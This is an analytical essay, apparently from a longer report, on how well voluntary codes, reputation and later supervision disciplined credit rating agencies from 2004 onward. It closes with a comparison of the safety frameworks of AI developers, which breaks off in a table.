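The most useful provision in AB 1405 for a voluntary code requires the auditor to report whether the company has followed its own safety standards, as far as the audit covers them. If Firm A hired a registered auditor to check its framework, the auditor would have to record the missing test. But the auditor gives the report to Firm A, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

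## Whether fear for their reputation kept rating agencies to their code, 2004 to 2008

When IOSCO published its code in December 2004, neither the European Union nor the United States had a regulator that supervised rating agencies' conduct. The SEC began supervising them in June 2007, under a law Congress passed in 2006. Until then, the agencies had little to fear from a breach except lost business, which IOSCO's Andrew Sheng had predicted would be enough to make them comply. In the deterrence condition, qF was close to zero, so deterrence depended almost entirely on pL.

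### Comparing the written codes

CESR advised against regulation in March 2005, but it still needed to see how the agencies applied the code. That December, CESR (2005) published a voluntary arrangement with Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Each agency would send CESR a public letter every year, explaining how it complied and where its own code departed from IOSCO's. CESR and the agencies would also meet once a year to discuss any problems. If a serious incident occurred with a borrower, the agency would explain it to the regulator in the borrower's country. Fitch and the Canadian agency DBRS joined later.

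The European Commission asked CESR to assess the agencies' daily practice as well as their written codes. But CESR could not inspect files, so it relied on the agencies' letters and answers and on questionnaires sent to people who used ratings.

CESR finished its first report in December 2006. Its press release, *CESR Publishes Its First Report To The European Commission* (Mondo Visione, 2007), said the four agencies' codes complied with IOSCO's "to a large extent". All four had trouble separating ratings from their other services and disclosing which ratings the borrower had not requested. Unsolicited ratings are sensitive because an agency could use a harsh one to press a company into becoming a client.

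The second report, CESR (2008), published that May, checked whether the agencies had dealt with these objections. In the table, "fixed" means that CESR now accepted the agency's code on that point, "open" means that it did not, and a dash means that it had raised no significant objection.

| IOSCO provision | DBRS | Fitch | Moody's | Standard & Poor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an independent person responsible for compliance | – | – | – | Fixed |
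| Separate ratings from other businesses | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Disclose the share of fees from other services | – | – | Fixed | – |
| Keep rating staff out of fee discussions | Open | Open | Fixed | – |
| Exclude staff with a personal conflict of interest | Fixed | – | – | – |
| Identify unsolicited ratings | Open | Open | Open | Open |

IOSCO's code had 52 provisions, so the four agencies' codes could depart from it on 208 points. CESR had objected to 14 of these and still objected to 10 in 2008. By the 2008 count, the written codes matched IOSCO's on about 95 percent of points.

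The argument over what agencies should keep separate from rating was mostly about one service, in which an agency tells a borrower how a planned step, such as a takeover, would affect its rating. DBRS, Fitch and Moody's considered this part of rating, but CESR considered it a side business that they should keep separate. Fitch still let some senior managers discuss fees with borrowers whose ratings they might take part in.

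CESR found one gap between text and practice. Fitch said its public website showed whether each borrower had requested its rating, but CESR looked there several times and could not find the information. Fitch blamed technical problems and said anyone could telephone its ratings desk.

The departures in the agencies' codes were public, so p was close to 1, yet the agencies kept most of them. Fitch wrote that ending its managers' involvement in fee discussions completely was not "practical or cost effective", and Standard & Poor's cited the accounting and tax consequences of making its ratings business a separate company. The agencies evidently expected the market loss from keeping the departures to be smaller than the fairly modest cost of ending them. Investors may have accepted the explanations, as "comply or explain" allows, and CESR was careful not to call the departures breaches. But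 CESR had hoped for a more rigorous response and concluded that the agencies had only partly met its expectations.

### What the SEC found in the agencies' files

The SEC's new powers let it examine the agencies' records, so it could check their conduct as well as their codes. Its staff spent ten months examining how Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated residential mortgage-backed securities and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) since January 2004. Residential mortgage-backed securities pay investors from a pool of home loans. CDOs pool bonds and other debts, often including pieces of mortgage securities. About 50 people went through more than 100,000 pages of internal records and over two million e-mails and instant messages, according to the magazine CFO.

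In July, SEC (2008) reported that none of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating these securities. They did not always record why they had departed from their models or why a rating committee had reached its decision. They also seemed to monitor existing ratings less thoroughly than they assigned new ones, and did not always manage conflicts of interest properly. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said that firms without enough staff "often cut corners".

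The trade magazine Risk reported in *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* that the number of staff rating CDOs at two agencies did not appear to keep pace with the number of deals. Internal documents showed that two agencies had issued some ratings while questions raised during the analysis were unresolved. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies* quoted an April 2007 e-mail in which an analyst complained that her firm's method captured less than half of a deal's risk and added that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

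IOSCO's code had called for written procedures, records to support each rating, sufficient staff and continued monitoring. CESR had no significant objection to the commitments on these points in the agencies' own codes, but the SEC found poor conduct in the same areas.

The examination also undermined the agencies' claim that no single client mattered much to them. The issuer of a mortgage security is usually a company created for that one deal, which makes it a tiny client. But the investment bank that arranges the deal may bring dozens more and can influence which agency gets the work, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, which draws on the staff's findings. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) found that 12 arrangers accounted for about 80 percent of a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An agency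 that lost one of these banks would lose far more than the 2 percent of revenue that Standard & Poor's had attributed to its largest client.

The SEC announced no enforcement action with the findings. The agencies agreed to make broad reforms.

### Top ratings beyond the agency's own model

A CDO divides its debt into layers, called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so losses fall on the lower tranches before reaching them. A larger top tranche leaves less beneath it to absorb losses. Banks wanted the top tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept a lower return on debt rated AAA, the highest grade.

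Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs with data from one of the leading agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would rate AAA with the share that received that rating. The agency's adjustments to the model's result, covered in more detail in an earlier version (Griffin and Tang, 2009), were positive in 84 percent of cases and added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

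The largest adjustments went to the CDOs that looked worst in the model. For the lowest fifth, the model supported an AAA tranche averaging 42.6 percent of the CDO, but the agency approved 69.4 percent. In a $100 million CDO, that would cut the cushion beneath the AAA tranche from $57.4 million to $30.6 million.

Analysts are supposed to use judgement, so such an adjustment could be justified. Griffin and Tang checked several possible reasons, including the experience of the CDO's manager and protections such as insurance, but these did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later. If the analysts had been adding useful information that the model lacked, those CDOs should have performed at least as well as the others.

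The agency also departed from its published limit on the probability of default for AAA debt. Until April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its weaker standard for AA. With both practices combined, the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to BBB, the lowest category of investment grade. The 2009 version estimated that correct ratings would have reduced the total value of the 916 CDOs by about $86 billion.

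Bad judgement could still explain some of this, so it helps to compare two departments within the agency. One rated new CDOs, and the other monitored them afterwards and had less to gain from winning the deal. Griffin and Tang (2011) report in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* that the rating department made more favourable assumptions. If it had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test. The CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

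All this evidence comes from a single agency, but it suggests why market pressure on that agency was weak. Investors could read the published standard, but they could not easily see how far the agency had moved from its model. That made p small while the housing market was rising, and the yields on new CDOs did not reflect the difference between the two departments' assumptions.

### When customers had another agency

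Corporate bonds offer a different test, because agencies had rated them for decades. They also show what happened when customers gained the extra choice the treasurers had wanted. Fitch began a series of mergers in 1997 and became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Its share of ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to study the two older agencies, allowing for general trends and for lasting differences between industries.

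As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the returns that investors demanded on the bonds, and Standard & Poor's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one comparison, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

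Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict anyway. They found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. They also repeated the analysis using growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 share, which later changes in an industry could not have affected.

Other studies disagree about this result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's market share, controlling differently for unobserved differences between industries, and found no link with inflated ratings. But *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated governments higher after Fitch gained share. There is therefore little evidence that another agency would improve ratings, and whether it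 made them worse is disputed.

Becker and Milbourn prefer an explanation that follows Klein and Leffler, in which competition lowers L by eroding the future profit that a good reputation protects. Competition may also raise G, if a generous rating now wins a client who would otherwise go to the rival.

Competition does not have this effect everywhere. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which the arrival of a second agency improved ratings of insurance companies, and other work in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and anyone can check their forecasts within months. An agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it is due, so customers may have to wait years to learn which agency was right.

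### Why a good name may not be enough

The agencies' usual defence was that inflating ratings would be too dangerous for their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument in a mathematical model. They found that reputation restrains an agency only when a large enough part of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it always inflates its ratings if its reputation is good enough.

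A better reputation makes a rating agency more likely to cheat. Investors believe an agency with an excellent name, so it can sell an inflated rating at full value, and another honest rating would do little to improve its standing.

A simplified example shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose an agency earns $1 billion a year, and inflating its ratings would raise its income from complex securities by half. Investors have a 50% chance of finding out, and if they do, the agency loses a year's income from its ordinary business.

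| Share of income from complex securities | Gain from inflating (G) | Expected market loss (pL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 million | $400 million | The agency stays honest |
| 50% | $250 million | $250 million | The two balance |
| 60% | $300 million | $200 million | The agency inflates |

These numbers are invented, but the industry did move in this direction. Structured finance, which includes mortgage securities and CDOs, brought in about a third of Moody's revenue in 2000 and more than 40 percent in 2006. Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things equal, the proportion of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years they studied.

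Their model concerns an agency's own decision to cheat. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) added two features of the market: issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value.

The ability to choose among ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has an independent 20 percent chance of rating a deal too highly by mistake. If the issuer asks one agency, the published rating will be too high 20 percent of the time. If it asks two and publishes the better rating, the figure is

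1 − 0.8² = 36 percent

It is about 49 percent with three agencies. For this reason, Bolton and colleagues found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly. An agency that notices it is losing deals also has a reason to become more lenient, which adds to G.

Companies that issue ordinary bonds in the United States have less scope to shop around for ratings, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost all of those bonds whether or not the issuer pays. A bank arranging a CDO, however, can withhold the information an agency needs, or pay a small fee to drop one agency and try another. CESR was concerned that agencies did not always disclose these abandoned ratings. IOSCO proposed that they should, but CESR doubted this would work, since a bank could change a deal slightly and present it as a new one.

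Trusting investors reduce both parts of the expected market loss. They are less likely to notice a bad rating, which lowers p, and less likely to demand a higher return afterwards, which lowers L. In the model, agencies therefore inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting, which is most likely in a boom. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, similarly treat the value of a reputation as changing with the economy. In a boom, fees are high and the defaults that would expose careless ratings are rare.

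### The agencies' defence

CESR's 2008 report also found no evidence that regulation would have affected the problems with subprime ratings, and the people CESR consulted agreed. This finding deserves some weight, because CESR had followed the agencies for three years and had no obvious reason to protect them. But CESR reached it two months before the SEC published what it had found inside the agencies.

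Standard & Poor's president Deven Sharma told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one", including homeowners, regulators and investors, had anticipated what was happening. He also said the SEC had found no evidence that his firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. His account of the SEC's findings seemed correct to Griffin and Tang. A few embarrassing e-mails among two million do not prove that analysts knowingly sold good ratings.

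The agencies also had poor information. The Financial Stability Forum, a group of national authorities and international regulators, concluded in April 2008 that the agencies had only a short history of subprime lending to draw on. They had underestimated how many borrowers would default together if the whole market fell, and pooling many loans offers little protection when that happens. Some lenders had also let standards slip or accepted fraudulent applications, which made the loans look safer than they were.

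Bad data and an unusual fall in house prices probably explain a large part of the losses. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had held its top rating, and better record-keeping probably would not have prevented most of those downgrades. But bad data and falling house prices do not explain why an agency approved larger AAA tranches than its own model supported using the same data, or why it applied its AA standard to AAA debt. Full compliance with the code might not have prevented the crisis, but the market still failed to make the agencies comply.

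CESR concluded that there were "no clear market sanctions" for departures from IOSCO's code. With so few agencies, customers often could not switch. Respondents to its consultation said the system's main weakness was the lack of any arbitration or enforcement mechanism. CESR nevertheless proposed a new international body, made up mostly of people from the market, that would monitor the agencies and "name and shame" those that broke the rules. Such a body might have raised p considerably, but it would have done little to raise L if customers still could not switch.

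### Customers who had to buy ratings

Supporters of market pressure can reply that the market was never free to punish the agencies. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, made this argument well before the crisis in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He argued that agencies prospered because they sold "regulatory licenses". American rules let some investors hold only bonds with certain ratings and made others set aside more capital for low-rated bonds, so borrowers needed approved ratings to sell to these investors.

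On this view, the law guarantees much of the demand for ratings and so limits L. If 60 percent of an agency's sales come from ratings that rules require, for example, an agency that loses all trust can lose only the other 40 percent, unless another approved agency takes its place. Partnoy wanted regulators to replace ratings with the extra return that investors demand for holding a risky bond, because that return changes as soon as investors become worried.

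Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* presents a model in which reputation can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay for them. Cole and Cooley think regulators' reliance on ratings distorted them more than payment by issuers did. CESR also accepted that official use of ratings could encourage investors to rely on them without doing their own analysis.

This argument is strong on why customers stayed but less convincing as a full explanation of the inflated ratings. Regulators had relied on ratings for decades, including long periods when corporate bond ratings worked reasonably well. Private contracts also created captive demand. Many investment funds promised their clients to hold only investment-grade bonds, and in July 2005 the bank Lehman Brothers began to count Fitch's ratings when deciding which bonds belonged in its widely used investment-grade index. Removing ratings from the law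 would have weakened this private demand only gradually.

### Other influences on the agencies

The years from 2004 to 2008 do not test market pressure alone, because the agencies faced the threat of supervision throughout. Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in September 2006. The law took effect on 26 June 2007, and the SEC registered the first ten agencies within a year. Registered agencies had to appoint a compliance officer, keep records and avoid certain conflicts of interest. The SEC could censure an agency or revoke its registration, so qF was no longer close to zero.

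Some of the improvements that CESR noted may therefore have resulted more from Congress's new law than from pressure by customers. Standard & Poor's fixed its code by making a chief compliance officer responsible for it, which the law required anyway. Moody's published its improved code in October 2007, four months after the law took effect.

The agency that Griffin and Tang studied began to apply its published AAA standard around 1 April 2007. The new law was less than three months away, but the subprime market was also starting to fail, so the timing does not show which prompted the change. IOSCO's code had not been enough, since the agency had been using the weaker standard since at least 1997 and continued for more than two years after the code appeared.

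The code also governed how agencies worked rather than how accurate their ratings were, so Becker and Milbourn's results do not prove that anyone broke it. The SEC's findings on records and staffing are better evidence of breaches, as is the agency's failure to apply its own published standard. But it is still debatable whether an agency broke a provision as vague as "sufficient resources".

### What the agencies lost

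Moody's accounts give a rough idea of how much the market punished it. Its revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, fell to about $1.76 billion in 2008, and did not pass its 2007 level again until 2011. From 2008 to 2010, revenue fell short of the 2007 level by a total of about $1.2 billion. That shortfall overstates the penalty for bad ratings, because the market for new CDOs had collapsed and a recession had reduced other borrowing.

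Few customers moved to another agency. In March 2008, an SEC commissioner put the combined market share of Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch at more than 90 percent. At the end of 2010, more than three years after the mass downgrades began, the three still accounted for about 97 percent of all outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the SEC. Standard & Poor's had about 42 percent, Moody's 37 percent and Fitch 18 percent. Shares of outstanding ratings change slowly, though, because many bonds last for years.

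## Whether supervision improved the rating agencies after the crisis

After the crisis, European and American lawmakers stopped relying on the agencies' customers to enforce good conduct. The European Union adopted its regulation on credit rating agencies in September 2009. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011), existing agencies had to apply for registration and comply with the new rules by 7 September 2010. On 1 July 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which had replaced CESR that January, became the agencies' only supervisor. Unlike CESR, ESMA can demand any document, question staff and inspect offices. It can also fine an agency or withdraw its registration.

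In the United States, the SEC could already register and examine rating agencies before the Dodd-Frank Act passed in July 2010. The Act required it to examine every registered agency each year, publish the main findings and set up an Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in 2012. The Act also made agencies easier to sue and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules, much as Partnoy had proposed.

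### What became of the code

Both regimes turned important parts of IOSCO's code into law, and in some places went further.

| Subject | IOSCO's 2004 code | European law | American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Rating staff should not discuss fees with the borrower | Rating staff may not take part in fee negotiations | An agency may not issue a rating if the people who determined it also negotiated the fee |
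| Consulting | Agencies should keep it separate from rating | Agencies may not offer it to borrowers they rate | An agency may not rate a security after advising on how to structure it |
| Records | Agencies should keep records that support their ratings | They must keep them for at least five years | They must keep them for at least three years |
| Unsolicited ratings | Agencies should identify them | They must identify them | A form published with each rating must identify them |
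| Deals shown to an agency that was not hired | No provision | The agency must disclose structured products it reviewed | No such duty, but the arranger must let other registered agencies see the same data |

Fitch had said it was impractical to keep all its managers out of fee discussions, but the new rules required it to exclude those who took part in the rating.

Neither law lets the regulator dictate ratings or the methods behind them. This addresses the Bond Market Association's worry that outside enforcement would destroy the analyst's judgement. It also means a regulator can punish an agency for ignoring its own method, but has little power over one that faithfully applies a bad method.

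IOSCO revised its code in 2008 and again in March 2015, when it added measures on governance, risk management and staff training. The code is still voluntary, and IOSCO still asks agencies to explain where they depart from it, but IOSCO now describes it as a complement to national laws. The code matters most in countries with no rating-agency law, and as a common reference for agencies that work in many countries.

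### What the examiners found

The SEC examined ten agencies in 2011, in its first examinations under Dodd-Frank. Cooley's *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)* reports that some had apparently failed to follow their own rating methods or to make timely and accurate disclosures. Two years later, according to Carrier Management (2013), one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their methods. All three large agencies and six smaller ones kept inadequate records of their rating decisions, which had been one of the SEC's main complaints in 2008.

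The 2014 examinations produced 25 essential findings. According to Strategic Finance, some people who worked on ratings or rating criteria at all three large agencies could see market share and revenue information. An analyst who knows how much business a lenient method would win may find it harder to reject that method.

Later reports were more favourable. By 2015 all the agencies understood their legal duties better, and many were building on earlier improvements, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC Issues Annual Report on Credit Rating Agencies* (2015). The 2018 examinations again showed better procedures, but ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that examiners still found agencies departing from their own criteria.

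That complaint recurred over seven years of supervision. The agencies may have barely changed, or yearly examinations may catch small lapses that nobody outside the agencies would have seen before 2007. A list of findings shows that supervision made detection much more likely, but it can't settle which explanation is right because it doesn't show how much each lapse affected a rating.

Detecting the agencies' failures did less to help customers, because the SEC's first three reports did not name the agencies at fault. An investor who learns that one large agency ignored its methods, but not which one, cannot take business elsewhere. The SEC still publishes its findings every year, most recently in April 2026 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). By law, the report must also cover whether the agencies have addressed earlier recommendations (SEC (2025)).

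ESMA names the agencies it punishes, and its *Sanctions and Enforcement* lists several cases about conduct that the old code had covered. ESMA fined DBRS €30,000 in 2015 over poor records and a weak compliance function. In 2020 it fined the German agency Scope €640,000 over how Scope had applied and revised its method for covered bonds. Scope appealed and lost.

One of the smaller cases bears out CESR's fear that official recognition would look like a stamp of quality. In 2025 ESMA fined the Italian agency Modefinance €420,000 for using ESMA's name in a way that suggested the regulator approved of the agency's ratings or activities.

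ESMA's latest case concerns the information that supervision depends on. In July 2026, it fined Moody's German company €2,145,000 for four breaches connected with incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data (ESMA, 2026). The reports left out some ratings and included others that Moody's had withdrawn, according to Investment Executive's *Moody's Germany fined by regulators*. The errors did not affect the ratings the public saw.

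### Whether the ratings got better

Better procedures need not produce better ratings, so researchers have compared the ratings themselves before and after the reforms. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, examines American corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012. After the Act passed, agencies gave lower ratings to comparable companies. They also gave more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Investors reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades gave them less information.

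A cautious rating can be less informative because an agency can avoid blame by warning about nearly everyone. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies are going to default. An agency under heavy criticism moves 200 more companies into junk, only 5 of which will default:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies rated junk | 200 | 400 |
| Junk companies that default | 40 | 45 |
| False warnings | 160 | 355 |
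| Investment-grade companies that default | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that a junk company defaults | 20% | 11% |

The agency now misses half as many defaults, which protects it from headlines like those about Enron. But a junk rating has become a much weaker sign of trouble, and sound companies that receive one pay more to borrow.

Dimitrov and colleagues explain their result with a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which advisers who fear looking biased slant their advice the other way, even when this contradicts their own information. The changes were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small share. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had the most valuable reputations to protect in those industries, according to Becker and Milbourn's argument about competition.

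In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017), deHaan reached a more favourable result, finding that American corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before it on several measures. Even so, investors and lenders relied on them less, which fits the idea that bad ratings of mortgage securities had damaged the agencies' reputation for corporate ratings too.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. In the example above, the agency misses fewer defaults but gives more false warnings, so whether it has improved depends on which error is measured. The studies also compare different periods, and neither isolates the effect of supervision. The SEC did not adopt its main set of rules under Dodd-Frank until 2014, two years after Dimitrov and colleagues' data end, so their result is better evidence about the effects of public anger and the threat of lawsuits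 than about those of inspections.

The threat of lawsuits was weaker than Congress had intended. Dodd-Frank exposed agencies to greater liability when a bond's official sale documents quoted their ratings. The agencies responded by refusing permission to quote them. Sale documents for securities backed by loans had to include ratings, so the refusal would have halted new sales of these securities. The SEC therefore stopped enforcing the requirement.

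In *Regulating rating agencies* (2022), Jones, Alsakka, ap Gwilym and Mantovan studied the ratings that the three largest agencies gave European banks, and their findings were similar to those of Dimitrov and colleagues. After the European reforms, the agencies became more cautious, gave more false warnings and issued less informative downgrades. These results are hard to interpret because ESMA took over supervision during the euro debt crisis, when many banks were in real danger. If a bank survived only because a government rescued it, a warning about it would look false. The evidence that the agencies became more cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that supervision changed the accuracy of their ratings.

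### What breaches cost the agencies

The largest penalties came from the US Justice Department and American states, which sued under laws against fraud and deception. The table lists them alongside some of the regulators' penalties. Each percentage is the penalty as a share of the group's worldwide revenue in the previous year, including businesses other than rating.

| Year | Authority | Agency and conduct | Amount | Share of revenue |
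|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SEC and two states | Standard & Poor's: a looser test for commercial mortgage securities than the one it had published | $77 million | 1.5% |
| 2015 | Justice Department and states | Standard & Poor's: claims of independence before the crisis | $1.375 billion | 27% |
| 2017 | Justice Department and states | Moody's: a looser standard for some top ratings than the one it had published before the crisis | $864 million | 24% |
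| 2021 | ESMA | Moody's: conflicts of interest involving large shareholders | €3.7 million | 0.1% |
| 2022 | SEC | Standard & Poor's: pressure from sales staff on analysts | $20 million | 0.2% |
| 2024 | SEC | Moody's: failure to preserve staff messages | $20 million | 0.3% |
| 2026 | ESMA | Moody's: incorrect data sent to ESMA | €2.1 million | 0.03% |

ESMA's fines on rating agencies from 2014 to July 2026 total about €18.5 million. The largest, €5.13 million in 2019, was for Fitch's failure to deal with conflicts of interest involving a large shareholder. The 2026 fine on Moody's equals about three hours of the group's revenue, which was a record $7.7 billion according to Moody's *2025 Annual Report*.

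The size of ESMA's fines doesn't necessarily reflect leniency, because European law sets a basic amount for each type of breach, never more than €750,000, and specifies how to adjust it. ESMA says it cannot deviate from this method. It can also withdraw an agency's registration, but removing one of the three largest agencies would disrupt the whole bond market, so the threat is not very credible for an ordinary breach.

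Many of the regulators' cases also concerned less serious failings than the settlements did. The best comparison is the SEC's 2015 case against Standard & Poor's. When the agency rated several securities in 2011, it tested whether rents and other income would cover the loan payments, but the test was easier than the one it described to investors. This resembles the conduct that Griffin and Tang found in CDOs, which drew no penalty at the time. Under supervision, the penalty came within about four years and included a one-year suspension from rating that type of security. Strategic Finance still described the sanctions as too mild to change the company's culture.

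The government's settlements were large enough to hurt, but they came late. Standard & Poor's paid in 2015 for conduct between 2004 and 2007. Firm A has a turnover of $10 billion, so a penalty of 24 to 27 percent of revenue would be $2.4 to $2.7 billion. That is well above the $1.5 billion needed to deter it when the chance of a penalty is one in five. But if Firm A paid nine years after the breach, the penalty would be worth only $1.0 to $1.1 billion on the day of the launch, at a 10 percent discount rate, and Firm A would skip the test.

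### Whether Standard & Poor's code was a promise

Standard & Poor's published its own code in September 2004, a month before IOSCO's consultation, and updated it in 2005 and 2007. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the code said that a fee from the issuer "must not be a factor" in the analysis and that ratings "shall not be affected" by a business relationship.

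The company acknowledged facts that are hard to reconcile with these promises. In 2004 the head of its CDO group set goals for updating its CDO rating model, including improving the results of investment-grade deals by two or three notches (steps on the rating scale) to win more of one type of business. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would badly hurt market share. In July 2005 an investment bank complained that a new version of the model would make the agency lose its advantage on certain deals. A manager then reported that the agency had "toned down and slowed down" the release.

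The Justice Department sued in February 2013 under a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting federally insured banks. It sought as much as $5 billion, according to Carrier Management (2013). The claim relied partly on the company's statements about its independence, including its code.

Standard & Poor's replied that such statements were "puffery", the legal term for sales talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on or a court to test. The government answered that many investors, regulators and legislators would be surprised to hear the company's repeated assurances called puffery (Karmasek, 2013, *U.S. asks federal court to deny S&P's motion to dismiss fraud lawsuit*).

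The company's argument had already succeeded in 2012, when a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a suit by its parent's shareholders. The court treated general statements about the integrity and objectivity of the company's ratings as puffery.

Judge David Carter in California disagreed in July 2013. He found that the statements were specific claims that seemed designed to make people rely on the company's current policies and practices, not "mere aspirational musings" (quoted in Posner, 2013, *S&P Loses the First Round Against the DOJ*). Standard & Poor's had also submitted its code to the SEC when it sought official recognition. The judge asked whether the company's ratings had added any value if nobody believed in its objectivity.

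The wording of the code mattered. According to Orrick, the judge pointed out in his tentative ruling that the statements were full of "shalls" and "must nots". Other parts of the same code said only that the company "endeavors to" avoid conflicts of interest, which is much easier to defend as an aspiration. The case therefore gives lawyers a good reason to choose the weaker wording when they draft codes.

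Standard & Poor's also argued that it could not have schemed to take money from investors, because issuers paid its fees. Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013) explains that the judge answered that issuers routinely passed those fees on to investors. The judge's answer matters for any code that mainly protects people other than the firm's direct customers. But Quinn Emanuel thought it unclear whether the ruling would help private investors, who sue under different laws.

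The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the company had committed fraud. The February 2015 settlement ended the case without a trial, and Standard & Poor's did not admit breaking the law. Half of the $1.375 billion was a federal penalty, and the other half went mainly to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement expressly covered the company's statements about its codes of conduct. A voluntary code had therefore helped the government obtain the payment, but only after investors had lost their money.

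### Issuer-pays and the three largest agencies

Supervision did not change who pays for most ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured securities, so that banks could no longer choose the most generous one. Duflo and colleagues tested a similar method on pollution auditors in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the plan with a study, which the SEC delivered in December 2012. The SEC never set up a system for assigning agencies.

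American rules bar an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that provided 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. This addresses the danger of a few banks supplying most of an agency's work, but it constrains small agencies more than large ones. An agency that earned $10 million last year may not rate a client that paid $1 million of it.

In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small American agency, from this rule. The company wanted to accept an unusually large order from an existing client. Egan-Jones (2026) objected that the refusal would reduce competition, and that investors pay for most of its ratings, which creates fewer conflicts of interest than when issuers pay. But investors can also want a generous rating if it reduces the capital they must hold.

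In August, the SEC again refused to officially recognise Egan-Jones's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities. The application contained inaccurate information about the firm's asset-backed business, according to *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026). Egan-Jones had given up both recognitions in 2013 to settle SEC charges that an earlier application had overstated its experience. The refusal does not affect its recognition for rating companies, banks and insurers, and the firm expects to resolve the SEC's concerns (Egan-Jones, 2026).

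Smaller agencies have gained market share in a few areas, especially asset-backed securities, but the market as a whole has changed little. Carrier Management reports that the three largest agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 96.5 percent at the end of 2012. More recent SEC figures, cited by Egan-Jones (2026), put Standard & Poor's share at 50 percent and Moody's at 31.7 percent, which together is slightly more than the two had at the end of 2010.

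The newest worry about inflated ratings concerns private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly rather than through public bond markets. Many of these ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with later defaults. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, warned that such ratings may be inflated across the market, according to a *Financial Times* article of October 2025 listed in an annex published by ESMA (2026). American insurers can often hold less capital against a loan with a better rating, so they have a reason to prefer a generous agency even when they pay for the rating themselves.

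## Whether a breach of an AI safety framework can be detected and proved

To reach the large settlements with Standard & Poor's and Moody's, the authorities relied on internal records they could demand and on published standards precise enough to compare with those records. An outsider who suspects an AI developer of breaking its safety framework usually has only what the company publishes.

### What the frameworks promise

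Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated September 2025) cover the same basic matters. The table gives one clause of each kind.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | A model can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | A model gives attackers enough extra help to cause severe harm | Very little, because the developer weighs the evidence |
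| Required safeguard | Filters against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its first ones | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | A safety case that the company finds adequate | Filters on public models, by trying to get past them |
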